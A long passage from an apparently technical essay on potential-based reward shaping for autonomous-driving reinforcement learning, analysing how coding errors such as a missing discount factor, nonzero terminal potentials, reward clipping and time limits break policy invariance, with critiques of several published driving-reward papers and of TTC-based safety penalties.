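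*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a potential based on the distance between two cars to help train a network that predicts collision risk. The network is separate from the driving policy, which trains one car to create dangerous situations for the other. Because collisions are rare, a potential of κ/d speeds up the network's training, where d is the distance between the cars and κ is a constant. The potential is added back afterwards to recover the predicted risk. The recovery is only approximate, because the network can't output a negative number, which it would need to do wherever the potential exceeds the risk. A reward designer could still use a predictor like this, since its estimate multiplied by the crash penalty, with a minus sign, would be a better-founded potential than a linear function of TTC.

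## What breaks the guarantee in practice?

The theorem covers an exact formula, and a program can depart from it unnoticed because the agent still trains and each shaping reward still looks plausible on its own. This mistake is easy to make at the last step of a drive.

### The potential of the last state

Over a drive of N steps, the shaping terms add up to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence the potential of the first state, but its actions affect where the drive ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two goals. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent is one step away from both, in a state with potential 0, it receives 1,000γ for entering the worthless goal and 100 + 10γ for entering the valuable one. The worthless goal gives the larger shaped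 reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes every discount factor mentioned so far.

Grześ lists three versions of the necessary condition in his slides. The 1999 paper required a shaping reward of zero for leaving a goal state, which has no effect because the agent never acts there. His 2010 doctoral thesis required a shaping reward of zero for the step into the goal. This doesn't fix the problem, because the total then contains the potential of the second-to-last state instead. The third version, which works, requires a potential of zero in the terminal state.

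Without discounting, every terminal state can also share the same nonzero potential, because this adds the same amount to every drive. Klassen's bicycle could therefore keep a potential of 9 at its only goal. With discounting, a shared positive potential adds more the sooner the drive ends, even if it ends in a crash.

When several agents learn together, a potential that isn't zero at the end of an episode can create a new equilibrium. In Devlin and Kudenko's coordination game, the agents did not learn to keep failing, even with a potential that favoured failure. But Grześ shows that failing becomes an equilibrium if the game stops after two moves and the failure state keeps a large enough potential.

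### A crash and a time limit

Take the TTC potential from the previous section, which is 0 at 4 seconds or more and falls to −10 at contact. Suppose that a car's TTC falls from 4 seconds to 3, 2 and 1, and that the car then crashes. The terminal state has a potential of zero, so without discounting the shaping rewards are

−2.5, −2.5, −2.5, +7.5.

A bonus of 7.5 for crashing only returns what the agent lost on the approach. If the car brakes at a TTC of 1 second instead, it recovers the same 7.5 as TTC rises again, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to prefer the crash. A designer who finds the bonus in the logs may well delete it, though.

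Deleting the bonus, as the rule in Grześ's thesis requires, changes the objective. A crash now has a shaping total of −7.5, while a drive that recovers still totals 0, so deletion in effect raises the crash penalty by 7.5. In the merging example, raising the penalty from 1,000 to 1,007.5 does not change the best policy, but deletion can matter more when the penalty is smaller. At ten steps a second, a car that hits its leader at a constant closing speed has a TTC of at most 0.1 seconds in the last state before impact, so the deleted bonus is nearly 10. If the crash penalty is only 10, as in some of the rewards that Knox and colleagues describe, deletion nearly doubles it.

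The extra penalty also varies between crashes. When another vehicle hits a car from behind on a clear road, the car's potential just before the impact is 0, so deleting the final shaping reward makes no difference.

Adding 10 to the potential of every non-terminal state moves the odd-looking reward elsewhere. The drive that crashes then ends with a reward of −2.5, while a car that arrives safely from an open road loses 10 in its last step. Both drives total −10, so a designer who deletes the loss on arrival gives the agent a bonus of 10 for finishing safely.

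Suppose the simulator reaches its time limit when TTC is 1 second, just before the crash. The right treatment depends on how the learning algorithm values the future. Some implementations treat a time limit as the end of the task and give the future a value of zero. Others treat it as an interruption and add the agent's estimate of the reward it would have received afterwards. Once the agent has learned the shaped values, that estimate is 7.5 higher than it would be without shaping, because the potential of the last state is −7.5.

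| How the drive ends | Shaping rewards | Shaping's part of the estimated future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, terminal potential zero | −2.5, −2.5, −2.5, +7.5 | none | 0 |
| Crash, last bonus deleted | −2.5, −2.5, −2.5, 0 | none | −7.5 |
| Time limit, future estimated, potential kept | −2.5, −2.5, −2.5 | +7.5 | 0 |
| Time limit, future worth zero, potential set to zero | −2.5, −2.5, +5 | none | 0 |
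| Time limit, future worth zero, potential kept | −2.5, −2.5, −2.5 | none | −7.5 |
| Time limit, future estimated, potential set to zero | −2.5, −2.5, +5 | +7.5 | +7.5 |

Grześ says that the potential must be zero wherever a trajectory stops, including at a time limit. He assumes that the algorithm gives the last state a value of zero, as in the fourth row. If a programmer follows his rule but the algorithm instead estimates the future return from the last state, the car is rewarded for being in danger when time runs out, as in the last row. An agent that can observe the time remaining could learn to close in on the car ahead just before the end.

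Planning algorithms that look a limited distance ahead have the same problem. In one test, the 2018 planner in *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search* simulated up to 20 steps of 2 seconds each. The paper describes its shaping as leaving the optimum unchanged, but it sets no condition on the last simulated state. With γ = 0.95, 36% of that state's potential would remain in each plan's score after 20 steps, so plans that end near the desired speed and lane would score better. The planner also groups actions into manoeuvres such as overtaking, and it scores each action within a manoeuvre using only the rewards up to the manoeuvre's end. The potential at that point also remains in the total. These remaining potentials change what the planner optimizes, though they may help by standing in for rewards beyond its horizon.

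### Leaving out γ

Programmers often use the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). It looks tidier than the correct term, because a car that stays at the same potential receives exactly zero. OmniGibson's *potential_reward*, a ready-made reward in a robotics simulator, is proportional to the difference in potential between time steps, and its documentation lists no discount factor among the parameters. The plain difference is correct if the agent does not discount. Otherwise it contains an extra reward:

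Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is the correct term. The rest is only 1% of the potential when γ = 0.99, which seems negligible. But the agent receives it at every step, and over an endless drive it adds up to

(1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the potential over the drive, with earlier states counting more. It can be as large as the potential itself. Moving γ closer to 1 doesn't help, because the extra reward at each step shrinks but the agent takes more steps into account.

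Suppose two cars start on an open road. One keeps its TTC above 4 seconds, while the other spends a fifth of its time, evenly spread, at a TTC of 2 seconds. The correct shaping term gives both cars a total of 0. Without γ, the second car loses about 1, the same as ten steps of a 0.1 time penalty. The error grows with the size of the potential. If the potential is the optimal expected return, which is the ideal choice, the error can be as large as the returns.

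A different mistake can reverse the sign, so that the shaping term rewards low TTC. Many simulators run several steps for each decision the agent makes. If the program adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each of four simulator steps, but the agent discounts by γ only once per decision, the three intermediate potentials don't cancel, and each adds −(1 − γ)Φ to the reward. At a TTC of 2 seconds, where the potential is −5, this adds 0.15 to the reward for each decision. The car that spends a fifth of its time there would gain about 3 over the drive. Calculating the term once per decision, from the first and last states, prevents this.

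### Clipped rewards

Some training programs clip rewards, replacing any reward outside a range such as −1 to 1 with the nearest limit. This keeps a single large reward from disrupting learning, but it also stops the shaping terms from cancelling.

For example, a car might change lanes behind a slower vehicle, so that TTC drops from 4 seconds to 2 in one step, and then fall back gradually until TTC returns to 4 seconds over 20 steps. Without discounting, the shaping rewards are −5 for the lane change and +0.25 for each step of the recovery, which sum to zero. Clipping turns the −5 into −1 and leaves the small rewards unchanged, so the manoeuvre now earns 4. If the car can return to its original lane and find another slow vehicle, it can earn 4 again, much as the bicycle earned reward by riding in circles.

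The opposite manoeuvre loses reward. If the car approaches a slow vehicle over 20 steps and then escapes into an empty lane, it loses 5 on the approach and gets back only 1, so clipping would discourage a sensible way out of danger.

Dividing all rewards by the same constant avoids the problem. Another option is to clip the original reward before adding an unclipped shaping term. The shaping then preserves the best policies for the clipped reward, but these may differ from the best policies for the original reward. If the reward is clipped at −1, for instance, a crash penalty of 50 counts the same as a penalty of 1.

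### Noisy and partial observations

A potential based on a noisy TTC reading doesn't necessarily break the guarantee. As with Devlin and Kudenko's random potentials, the terms cancel if the program uses the same value when the car arrives in a state and when it leaves. The agent also doesn't need to observe the information used to calculate the potential. If a designer calculates it from the simulator's exact positions while the agent sees only camera images, the return of every policy still shifts by the same average amount.

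The guarantee can break when the program calculates the potential of the same state twice and gets different values. Suppose another car cuts in. At the end of that step, the program still measures TTC to the old leader and finds a potential of 0. At the start of the next step, it measures TTC to the new leader and finds −5. The agent then gains 5 as it drops back, without having lost 5 for the cut-in. Random measurement errors are less harmful because they average out if both readings have the same average error.

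Agents that learn from single steps can also go wrong when different states look alike. A single image may show a gap of 20 metres without revealing the closing speed. Suppose that in half of such moments the car is closing at 10 m/s, with a potential of −5, and in the other half the gap is steady, with a potential of 0. The agent has only one estimate for both, and shaping raises it by the average, 2.5. If two actions from the same state lead to the steady gap and the closing one, their shaping rewards differ by 5. The estimate for the next moment is the same either way, so nothing offsets that difference, and the term works like a direct penalty for closing in. Giving the agent several recent images reduces the error by letting it estimate the closing speed.

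One check catches most of these faults. For each drive that ends in a terminal state, the designer adds up the shaping rewards exactly as the agent received them, using the agent's discounting. The total should equal minus the potential of the first state. A missing γ, a nonzero terminal potential, clipping or a mismatched leader will usually change this total. The check can't reveal a problem with states that look alike, because the rewards are correct in that case.

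### Can an invariant term make driving more comfortable?

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) turn a list of written requirements into a potential in *HPRS*, short for hierarchical potential-based reward shaping. In their main driving task, a car must complete a lap of a track without hitting the walls. It should also meet five comfort requirements: stay near the centre, keep above a minimum speed, keep below a maximum speed, steer gently and change its controls smoothly. A second task adds a car ahead, which the agent must not hit and should follow at a comfortable distance.

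Each requirement has a score between 0 and 1, and more important requirements multiply less important ones. For the main task, the potential is

Ψ = safety + safety × progress + safety × progress × comfort,

where comfort is the sum of the five comfort scores. Safety is 0 if the car hits a wall and 1 otherwise, and progress is the fraction of the lap completed. The potential can therefore reach 7 at the finish line, and it is 0 after a collision with a wall.

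The base reward, before shaping, is 1 for completing the lap and 0 otherwise. A drive ends when the car violates a safety requirement, finishes the lap or runs out of time. Berducci and colleagues state that their shaping preserves the optimal policies, and they reproduce the 1999 proof without discounting. Their version subtracts Ψ from the Q-values in every state. The car can earn no more reward after reaching a terminal state, so the Q-values there must be zero with or without shaping, and the proof works only if Ψ is zero there too. Neither the proof nor the shaping formula sets Ψ to zero in terminal states. Berducci and colleagues also trained all their agents with γ = 0.99, while the shaping formula has no γ.

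These details matter because adding comfort requirements to the potential changed how the agents behaved. Berducci and colleagues trained agents with and without those requirements and tested each agent in 50 episodes. The requirements improved comfort in all eight tasks, and the driving agents steered less sharply and changed their controls more smoothly. Yet the base reward has no term for comfort. It ranks two cars equally if they complete the lap in the same number of steps, and a potential-based term would have to keep that ranking.

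Because γ is missing, the agent has a direct incentive for comfort. Suppose a car completes a lap at a steady pace in 200 steps. The table compares the reward for finishing with the extra reward for fully meeting one comfort requirement throughout the lap instead of violating it as badly as possible. All values are discounted to the start of the lap.

| Source of reward | Value |
|---|---|
| Completing the lap, base reward | 0.14 |
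| One comfort requirement, correct potential-based term | 0 |
| One comfort requirement, γ left out, terminal potential zero | 0.30 |
| One comfort requirement, γ left out, terminal potential kept | 0.43 |

If the code follows the printed formula, meeting a single comfort requirement is worth about three times the base reward for finishing. Even with a terminal potential of zero, it is worth about twice that reward.

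The improvement could also have other causes. Without discounting, all policies that reliably complete the lap in time are equally good under the base reward, and shaping can influence which of them the agent finds. With γ = 0.99, the base reward favours the fastest reliable lap, which leaves fewer ties. Training also stops before the agent reaches an exact optimum, so shaping could still affect the final policy. Repeating the experiment with γ in the formula and zero potential in terminal states would show how much of the improvement depends on the errors.

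Berducci and colleagues got good driving results by the measures they used. On each task, HPRS came within 5% of the best reward design they tested. They also transferred the agents to physical one-tenth-scale race cars. One car drove a full lap smoothly, and another followed a leading vehicle at a comfortable distance.

The car-following task comes closest of these driving experiments to testing a distance potential, because part of Ψ depends on the gap to the car ahead. But the comparison removed the distance, steering and smoothness requirements together, so it doesn't show what the distance part contributed.

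### A shaping term that supplies the task

Han and colleagues prove that their shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and their proof correctly uses γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). They then describe the discounted total of this term as something for the agent to maximize, but the agent can't influence it on an endless drive.

The form they implemented is different. It rewards the rate at which the potential changes per second, calculated from the slope of the potential and the car's velocity. This is roughly the plain difference divided by the step length of 0.1 seconds. It leaves out γ, although the agents discount by 0.996 per step. (As printed, the formula for sideways movement also has the wrong sign and would reward leaving the target lane. The paper's maps of the reward show the intended direction, so this is presumably a misprint.)

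The potential rises as the car approaches a target point and is highest in the lane the car needs, with a value of 1 at the target and 0.5 one lane to the side. For a single controlled car, the weighted shaping reward at each step is about 90 times the change in potential. If the target is at the end of the 250-metre road, a car that leaves in the lane it needs collects about 90 before discounting, and a car that leaves one lane away collects about 45. Han and colleagues cite Grześ's paper but set no condition on the last state, so these amounts are never subtracted.

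Only this shaping term gives the car a reason to reach its target lane. If it left the optimal policy unchanged, that policy could ignore the lane. The term therefore works only because it breaks the guarantee, and "true reward" would describe it better than "shaping".

The second part of the reward depends directly on the action. After weighting, a single controlled car earns 1 for each step in which it accelerates, or holds its speed at 28 m/s or more. This term fails the loop test because a car travelling at 20 m/s can speed up for one step and slow down in the next, returning to 20 m/s with a bonus of 1 for each pair of steps. A car that holds a steady 20 m/s earns no bonus.

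The TTC penalty is outside the potential. It starts when TTC falls to 3 seconds and approaches 2 per step near contact. The bonus for accelerating is larger than this penalty until TTC falls to about 1 second. Continuing to accelerate towards another car isn't necessarily the best policy, because later penalties and a collision also count, but the balance between speed and safety depends on the weights, which no invariance theorem protects.

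Han and colleagues tested the complete reward in simulated traffic with human-driven and automated vehicles. It gave the best overall traffic score of the four reward designs with each of three learning algorithms. With one of them, QMIX, only this design quickly reduced collisions to nearly zero, and it also gave the highest average speed. It also performed best in a tree-search planner. The comparison changes the shaping, the acceleration bonus and other terms together, so it can't show whether the potential was responsible. A variant that subtracted a running average from the reward did badly, with up to 0.145 collisions per hour.

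### Is a penalty for human intervention potential-based?

In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one behind the CarRacing experiment, let a person take control whenever the agent drives badly. The agent receives a penalty of 10 when each takeover begins, the same as for a collision. An appendix offers a proof that the takeover penalty is potential-based and so leaves the best policy unchanged.

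The proof divides states into acceptable and unacceptable, and assumes that the person always intervenes when the next state would be unacceptable. It gives unacceptable states a potential of −10/γ and all others 0. A step from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one then has a shaping reward of γ × (−10/γ) − 0 = −10, which matches the penalty. A step between two acceptable states has a shaping reward of 0, which also matches.

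The proof does not check what happens next, and the penalty fails in each case:

- If the car enters an unacceptable state and later recovers, a potential-based term must add 10/γ when it leaves. With their γ of 0.95, that is about +10.5. The actual reward adds nothing.
- If the drive ends in the unacceptable state, that state is terminal and needs a potential of zero, so the term can't subtract 10 on the way in.
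- If the person takes over in time and the car never enters the unacceptable state, it has moved between two acceptable states. The potential-based term is then 0, but the agent still loses 10.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge a separate weakness. The potential must be a stable function of the state, but people differ in what they find unacceptable, and one person's judgement varies with tiredness and mood. The proof would still fail even if that person's judgement were perfectly consistent.

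The penalty may still be harmless if the best policy never prompts a takeover, because that policy then never incurs it. This requires a supervisor who never interrupts good driving. A cautious supervisor who takes over during safe but close merges would push the agent towards waiting.

In the experiments, a program that imitated a person's driving intervened under fixed conditions, which removed the variation in judgement. The agents learned to make an unprotected left turn and to steer in heavy traffic in CARLA. Wu and colleagues left the intervention penalty out of the training rewards they reported, so their learning curves show progress on the original reward. On the left turn, their method matched the best final reward of the competing methods in fewer than 50 episodes. In 50 test drives on a route of about 21 metres, its average survival distance was 21.28 metres, compared with 20.37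 and 20.87 for two other methods that used human guidance.

Both of those methods also penalized interventions, so the difference between them and the new method can't come from the penalty alone. In a separate comparison, Wu and colleagues found that the penalty helped, but choosing which human demonstrations to replay during training was crucial to final performance. A penalty can speed up learning whether or not it is potential-based, so this result doesn't support the proof.

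## When should a safety term change the policy?

Policy invariance is useful only if the best policy under the true reward is one the designer would want on the road. A potential-based term preserves that policy even if it is reckless.

Suppose that a crash in the merging example should carry a penalty of 30,000, but that the other drivers in the simulator always brake in time, so the agent never crashes. In the simulator, merging now returns −60 and waiting returns −70. A potential-based term of any size leaves that difference at 10. On the road, where merging now has a crash probability of 0.001 and waiting has 0.0005, the returns are −90 and −85, so waiting is better. The same problem arises if the simulator is realistic but the designer sets the crash penalty at 1,000. An invariant term also cannot make the optimal policy keep a larger gap than is optimal under the true reward.

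There is still a good argument for invariance. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can seem to help because the agent learns faster, even when it has changed the ranking of policies and lowered the best performance the agent can reach. They also note that "safe" reward shaping means shaping that is guaranteed not to harm learning, and the term does not refer to people's safety.

A designer can meet both concerns by correcting the objective openly. To get larger gaps, the designer can add a term for them to the true reward or impose a limit on risk. The agent may then receive the same rewards as if the term had been called shaping, but the designer has to justify its weight, and can test the whole reward by comparing how it scores different drives and calculating how much crash risk it permits. Any further shaping terms can be potential-based, so that they preserve the optimal policies under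 the corrected objective.

Abouelazm and colleagues found that existing standards, including ISO 26262 and SOTIF, do not define safety in a form that a reward function could use, which leaves the designer with little help in choosing that objective. One repair they describe makes the crash penalty proportional to v² + 0.5, where v is the car's speed, and needs no surrogate measure. A crash at 10 m/s then receives about four times the penalty of one at 5 m/s.

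### Charging for the risk instead of the crash

One kind of running safety penalty leaves every policy's expected return exactly as it was. Let K be the crash penalty and h(s, a) the probability that taking action a in state s leads to a crash in the next step. If r̄(s, a) is the expected reward from everything else in that step, the expected reward is

r̄(s, a) − K·h(s, a).

Now suppose the designer removes the crash penalty and instead subtracts K·h(s, a) at every step, whether or not the car crashes. The expected reward for the step is the same. Since this holds for every state and action, and the change does not affect where the car goes next, the discounted sum is the same for every policy. (A crash must still end the drive, or the agent would go on collecting rewards after it.)

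This replacement fails the loop test, so it isn't potential-based. This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, because the theorem applies to guarantees that hold under all dynamics, and the designer calculated h for only one environment.

Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible next states while preserving the expected reward for each state and action. They prove that two reward functions give a policy the same Q-values exactly when they differ only in this way. They also consider an agent that chooses every action with some probability, favouring those with higher Q-values. The only changes that always preserve this agent's behaviour are S′-redistribution, potential-based shaping and combinations of the two. An agent that takes only optimal actions also behaves the same under some other changes, such as added penalties that it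 never incurs.

The guarantee depends on the dynamics staying the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities differ between training and deployment, a redistributed reward can take any expected value in the affected states. The risk penalty is less fragile because its error is K times the change in crash probability. But if worn brakes doubled the crash probability of merging to 0.002, an ordinary crash penalty of 30,000 would lower the agent's expected reward by 60, while a risk penalty based on the old probability would still lower it by only 30.

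If the whole merge is a single decision, the replacement also makes learning much easier, because the agent receives a penalty of 30 on every merge instead of 30,000 on one merge in a thousand. Most of this benefit disappears when the agent acts ten times a second. At constant speeds, a car can crash in the next step only if its TTC is 0.1 seconds or less, so h is zero for almost the entire approach and becomes nonzero too late to be useful.

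A forecast over several seconds gives an earlier warning, but it is no longer h. If the penalty at each step is K times the probability of a crash within the next 4 seconds, and there are ten steps a second, the agent is penalized up to 40 times for the same crash. Dividing the penalty by 40 corrects the total if there is no discounting and the crash comes at least 4 seconds into the drive. Even then, the forecast depends on what the car does over those 4 seconds, so the penalty is correct only for policies that match the driving behavior used to compute the forecast. Using the forecast as a potential avoids both problems.

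### Paying twice for the same crash

Designers who add a risk penalty usually keep the crash penalty. If the risk penalty equals K·h, the expected penalty per crash doubles from K to 2K. With a crash penalty of 12,000, the returns in the merging example are −72 for merging now, −72.6 for merging gently and −76 for waiting. Adding the exact risk penalty changes them to −84, −82.2 and −82. The best action changes from merging now to waiting, although the designer only meant to describe the same risk in more detail.

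Keeping both is correct when each covers a different part of the risk. If the simulator produces too few crashes, the missing cost at each step is

K·[h on the road − h in the simulator].

For example, if merging has a crash probability of 0.001 on the road and 0.0002 in the simulator, the ordinary penalty accounts for a fifth of the expected loss from crashes, and the extra term should account for the rest. The simulated drive also continues after most events that would be crashes on the road, so K has to include the reward the car would have lost by crashing. Such a term is meant to change the best policy for the simulator.

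### Can TTC stand in for crash probability?

A designer without an estimate of crash probability might try to match the total cost with a TTC penalty. If a crash costs 30,000, merging now has an expected crash cost of 30. It also involves 3 seconds of low TTC, so a penalty of 10 per second gives the right total for that policy. The table shows how the other policies' totals change if this penalty replaces the crash penalty.

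| Policy | Drive | Crash probability | Low TTC | Return with crash penalty | Return with TTC penalty instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge now | 60 s | 0.001 | 3 s | −90 | −90 |
| Merge gently | 63 s | 0.0008 | 1 s | −87 | −73 |
| Tailgate at matched speed | 62 s | 0.003 | 0 s | −152 | **−62** |
| Wait | 70 s | 0.0005 | 0 s | **−85** | −70 |

The TTC penalty makes the most dangerous policy the best one. As in the earlier tailgating example, no penalty weight can make waiting the best policy. The penalty would work only if crash probability rose in proportion to exposure across all the policies the agent might choose.

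Evidence from real traffic gives little reason to expect time-to-collision (TTC) to measure absolute collision risk. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) finds the link between TTC and collision risk ambiguous from 1 to 2.5 seconds, since many events below 1.5 seconds end safely. Correlations between such events and crashes vary with the setting, threshold and study design. The paper considers surrogate measures reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk. A reward needs absolute risk because the agent has to weigh it against seconds of delay.

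Some researchers estimate absolute risk with extreme value theory, fitting a distribution to the closest near misses and extrapolating it to the point of contact. *Simulating the Unseen* objects that the estimate depends on strong assumptions about the distribution's tail, which are hard to verify where crashes are rare. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) criticizes TTC and similar measures more generally for deriving risk from simple assumptions about motion, such as constant velocity, rather than from observed collisions.

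We can convert the weights in published rewards into implied crash probabilities. At a TTC of 2 seconds, Kumar and colleagues' penalty is 1.125 per step of 0.04 seconds. If the penalty for a crash is 50, this equals the expected penalty from a 2.25% chance of crashing in each step, or about 43% over a full second. If the crash penalty is 2,500, as a literal reading of their formula suggests, the implied probability is about 1% per second. The first probability seems far too high for ordinary traffic. I would be suspicious of the second too, because their reward also keeps the crash penalty.

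Better data would not fully solve the problem, because a calibration based on human drivers describes how often humans crash at a given TTC. A trained agent reacts differently, and it has an incentive to find manoeuvres, such as tailgating, where the human relationship between TTC and crash rate no longer holds.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A designer who can't say what a second of low TTC should cost may find it easier to say how much is acceptable. The problem is then to maximize the true return J(π) while keeping the expected exposure C(π) at or below a limit d. A common method trains the agent on

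J(π) − λ·(C(π) − d)

and adjusts the multiplier λ during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it is below it.

With the original crash penalty of 1,000, merging now has a true return of −61 and an exposure of 3 seconds, while merging gently has a return of −63.8 and an exposure of 1 second. If the limit is 4 seconds, merging now already meets it, so λ stays at zero and the best policy does not change, whereas a fixed penalty of 2 per second would change it. If the limit is 2 seconds, λ rises until it passes 1.4 and the agent switches to merging gently. Exposure is then below the limit, so λ falls back below 1.4 and the agent returns to merging now. The best policy under this limit merges now in half the drives and gently in the other half, for an average true return of −62.4.

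That is 1.4 below the original optimum, so a limit doesn't preserve the best policy unless that policy already meets it. Once λ has settled, the agent faces the same trade-off as under a fixed penalty of that size. But if the designer moves the car to busier traffic and continues training, λ rises in response to the limit on exposure, whereas a fixed weight would let exposure rise.

Switching back and forth can make training harder. *Motion-Safety-Set Guided PID-Lagrangian Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) adjusts its multiplier with a PID controller, which can damp the swings because it responds to the current excess and its rate of change as well as the accumulated total. It uses separate networks to estimate future cost and future reward. The paper also criticizes safety criteria based only on the present moment, because a state that looks safe can become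 unsafe during an aggressive manoeuvre. The same criticism can be made of a limit on TTC exposure. The paper bases its own cost on a set of states meant to allow for future motion.

A limit on average exposure also does little to restrict exposure in any one drive. In the earlier variant where the gentle merge takes 68 seconds and returns −68.8, an agent with a limit of 1 second can do better by merging immediately in a third of drives and waiting in the rest. Its average exposure is then 1 second and its average return is −67.3, but each drive in which it merges immediately has 3 seconds of low TTC. Krasowski (2024) makes the general point in a doctoral thesis on motion planning that methods that handle safety through the reward or constrained optimization achieve it only in expectation.

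The limit can apply to crashes instead of low TTC, which avoids the need to calibrate TTC. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a software package for comparing such methods, includes a driving task in the MetaDrive simulator with a cost of 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. In the original merging example, a crash limit of 0.0008 selects the gentle merge and rules out always tailgating, whereas a limit of zero on low TTC would select tailgating. But a cost that appears only at the crash gives a late signal, which is the problem that led designers to use TTC.

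*RefineDrive* (2026) gives safety strict priority instead of an average limit. It scores whole trajectories for a driving model that takes in images and language. A trajectory counts as safe only if it avoids collisions, stays on the drivable area and passes a TTC check. Only safe trajectories receive a bonus and a reward for progress. Every trajectory also receives a continuous safety score, weighted less for safe ones, so the reward still distinguishes a near miss from a bad crash.

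Every safe trajectory therefore outscores every unsafe one, whereas CaRL's TTC factor only halves the reward for progress. If each option in the merging example were one trajectory and any low TTC failed the check, waiting would beat both ordinary merges no matter how long it took. That is defensible if the designer wants to rule out low TTC however much progress is lost, but the TTC threshold is then as strict a constraint as the ban on collisions.

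### A risk penalty at intersections

*Balancing Progress and Safety*, a 2025 paper by Abouelazm and five colleagues, adds a risk penalty with the stated aim of making the car safer. The penalty has two parts, each with a weight of 0.5 and a maximum of 1 before weighting:

- The geometric part rises when the car comes within a fixed clearance of another vehicle or obstacle, 2 metres lengthways and 0.5 metres sideways.
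- The dynamic part uses a clearance that grows with speed. It adapts Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances under worst-case braking. A car following another at 4 m/s needs about 4.7 metres.

For crossing vehicles, the dynamic part uses TTC instead:

−log₁₀(TTC/7 s), kept between 0 and 1.

This gives 0 at 7 seconds, 0.54 at 2 seconds and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less. If several vehicles are nearby, only the one with the highest risk counts.

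Like the other running penalties, the risk penalty isn't potential-based. The reward also keeps a crash penalty of 25 to 50, depending on the car's speed. If the risk penalty accurately measured crash probability, the agent would be penalized twice for the same risk, but the paper chooses the risk penalty's parameters to match the safety framework, not observed crash rates.

The researchers wanted to keep a car from hitting an obstacle to stop the penalties for waiting. They removed the penalty for running out of time, but another term still penalizes deviation from the desired speed, by 0.125 per step for a stationary car. Without discounting, 200 steps of waiting therefore incur the same total penalty as a collision at close to zero speed. The geometric penalty can increase that total if the car waits near the obstacle.

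The researchers trained agents in CARLA to cross intersections without traffic lights, using camera and laser-scanner data. The table compares the full reward with a version that omits the risk penalty, on intersections the agents had not seen in training. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic density | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal | Average speed |
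|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% | 3.26 → 3.47 m/s |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% | 3.13 → 3.11 m/s |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% | 2.91 → 2.78 m/s |

The paper reports an average reduction in collisions of 21%, which matches the difference in percentage points. Relative to the agents without the risk penalty, the reduction is about 40%. An increase in drives that left the road offsets nearly half of it. The researchers call the increase at high density a necessary trade-off between keeping a distance and finishing the task. I doubt the trade-off is necessary, because this reward penalizes leaving the road at least as heavily as any collision. The increase may be a failure of training, or the agent may have learned that leaving the road also ends the risk penalties.

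The risk penalty helped, but these results don't show that it helped by changing the best policy. Even without the penalty, the reward subtracted at least 25 for a collision and added at least 25 for reaching the goal, so an agent that crashed in more than a third of its drives was probably far from the best policy for its reward. The agent may have learned earlier from the penalty which situations were dangerous. If so, a potential built from the same risk measure might also have helped, without altering the objective.

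### Is the Safety Potential a potential?

*Predictive Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles Using Safety Potential* (2025) argues that distance and TTC describe only the current geometry and often miss how an encounter between several vehicles will unfold. Its reward uses a short forecast of how much the vehicles' paths will overlap, weighted by time. The agent controls the throttle and brake at a roundabout in CARLA. The paper reports its results as differences from the Safety Potential agent, and the other figures are derived from these.

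| Safety term | Success | Collisions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 21.75% | 0.25% |
| Distance | 81% | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| TTC | 88.25% | 10.25% | 1.5% |
| Safety Potential | 94% | 3% | 3% |

Adding a simple rule that intervenes when the trained car gets into danger cut collisions to below 1% without reducing success. The TTC term roughly halved collisions. If the agents' rewards differed only in the safety term, this is a more direct test of TTC than the CaRL and nuPlan comparisons. The distance term reduced collisions nearly as much, but more of its drives ended in neither success nor a collision. Those cars may have waited too long, as one would expect in a roundabout when the reward penalizes being near other vehicles.

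The name "safety potential" comes from the Safety Force Field, a collision-avoidance framework developed by NVIDIA, according to Criticality Metrics' *Safety Potential (SP)*. It does not come from potential-based shaping. The framework assumes that every vehicle has a safe procedure, such as emergency braking, that brings it to a stop. A vehicle's claimed set is the area it could sweep through during that procedure. The potential is a number that rates the danger to two vehicles, and it must be positive when their claimed sets overlap. In one version, the time between the predicted collision and the moment a vehicle could have stopped is calculated for each vehicle, and the potential combines the two results. If the paths meet in 1 second and the cars need 3 and 2 seconds to stop, the intervals are 2 and 1 seconds, and simply adding them gives a potential of 3.

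In *Rationale-aware Autonomous Driving Policy utilizing Safety Force Field implemented on CARLA Simulator*, Suk, Kim and colleagues (2022) calculated the potential from the area where predicted claimed sets overlap. They used it to control a car directly and suggested using it as a reward for reinforcement learning in future work. In traffic without aggressive drivers, their car averaged 1.40 arrivals per test, compared with 0.30 for a car using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and drove longer without an accident. With aggressive drivers, it still arrived more often but had accidents sooner.

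The 2025 paper describes its method as injecting the risk measure "directly into the reward", which suggests a running penalty rather than a difference of potentials. If so, the term fails the loop test despite its name.

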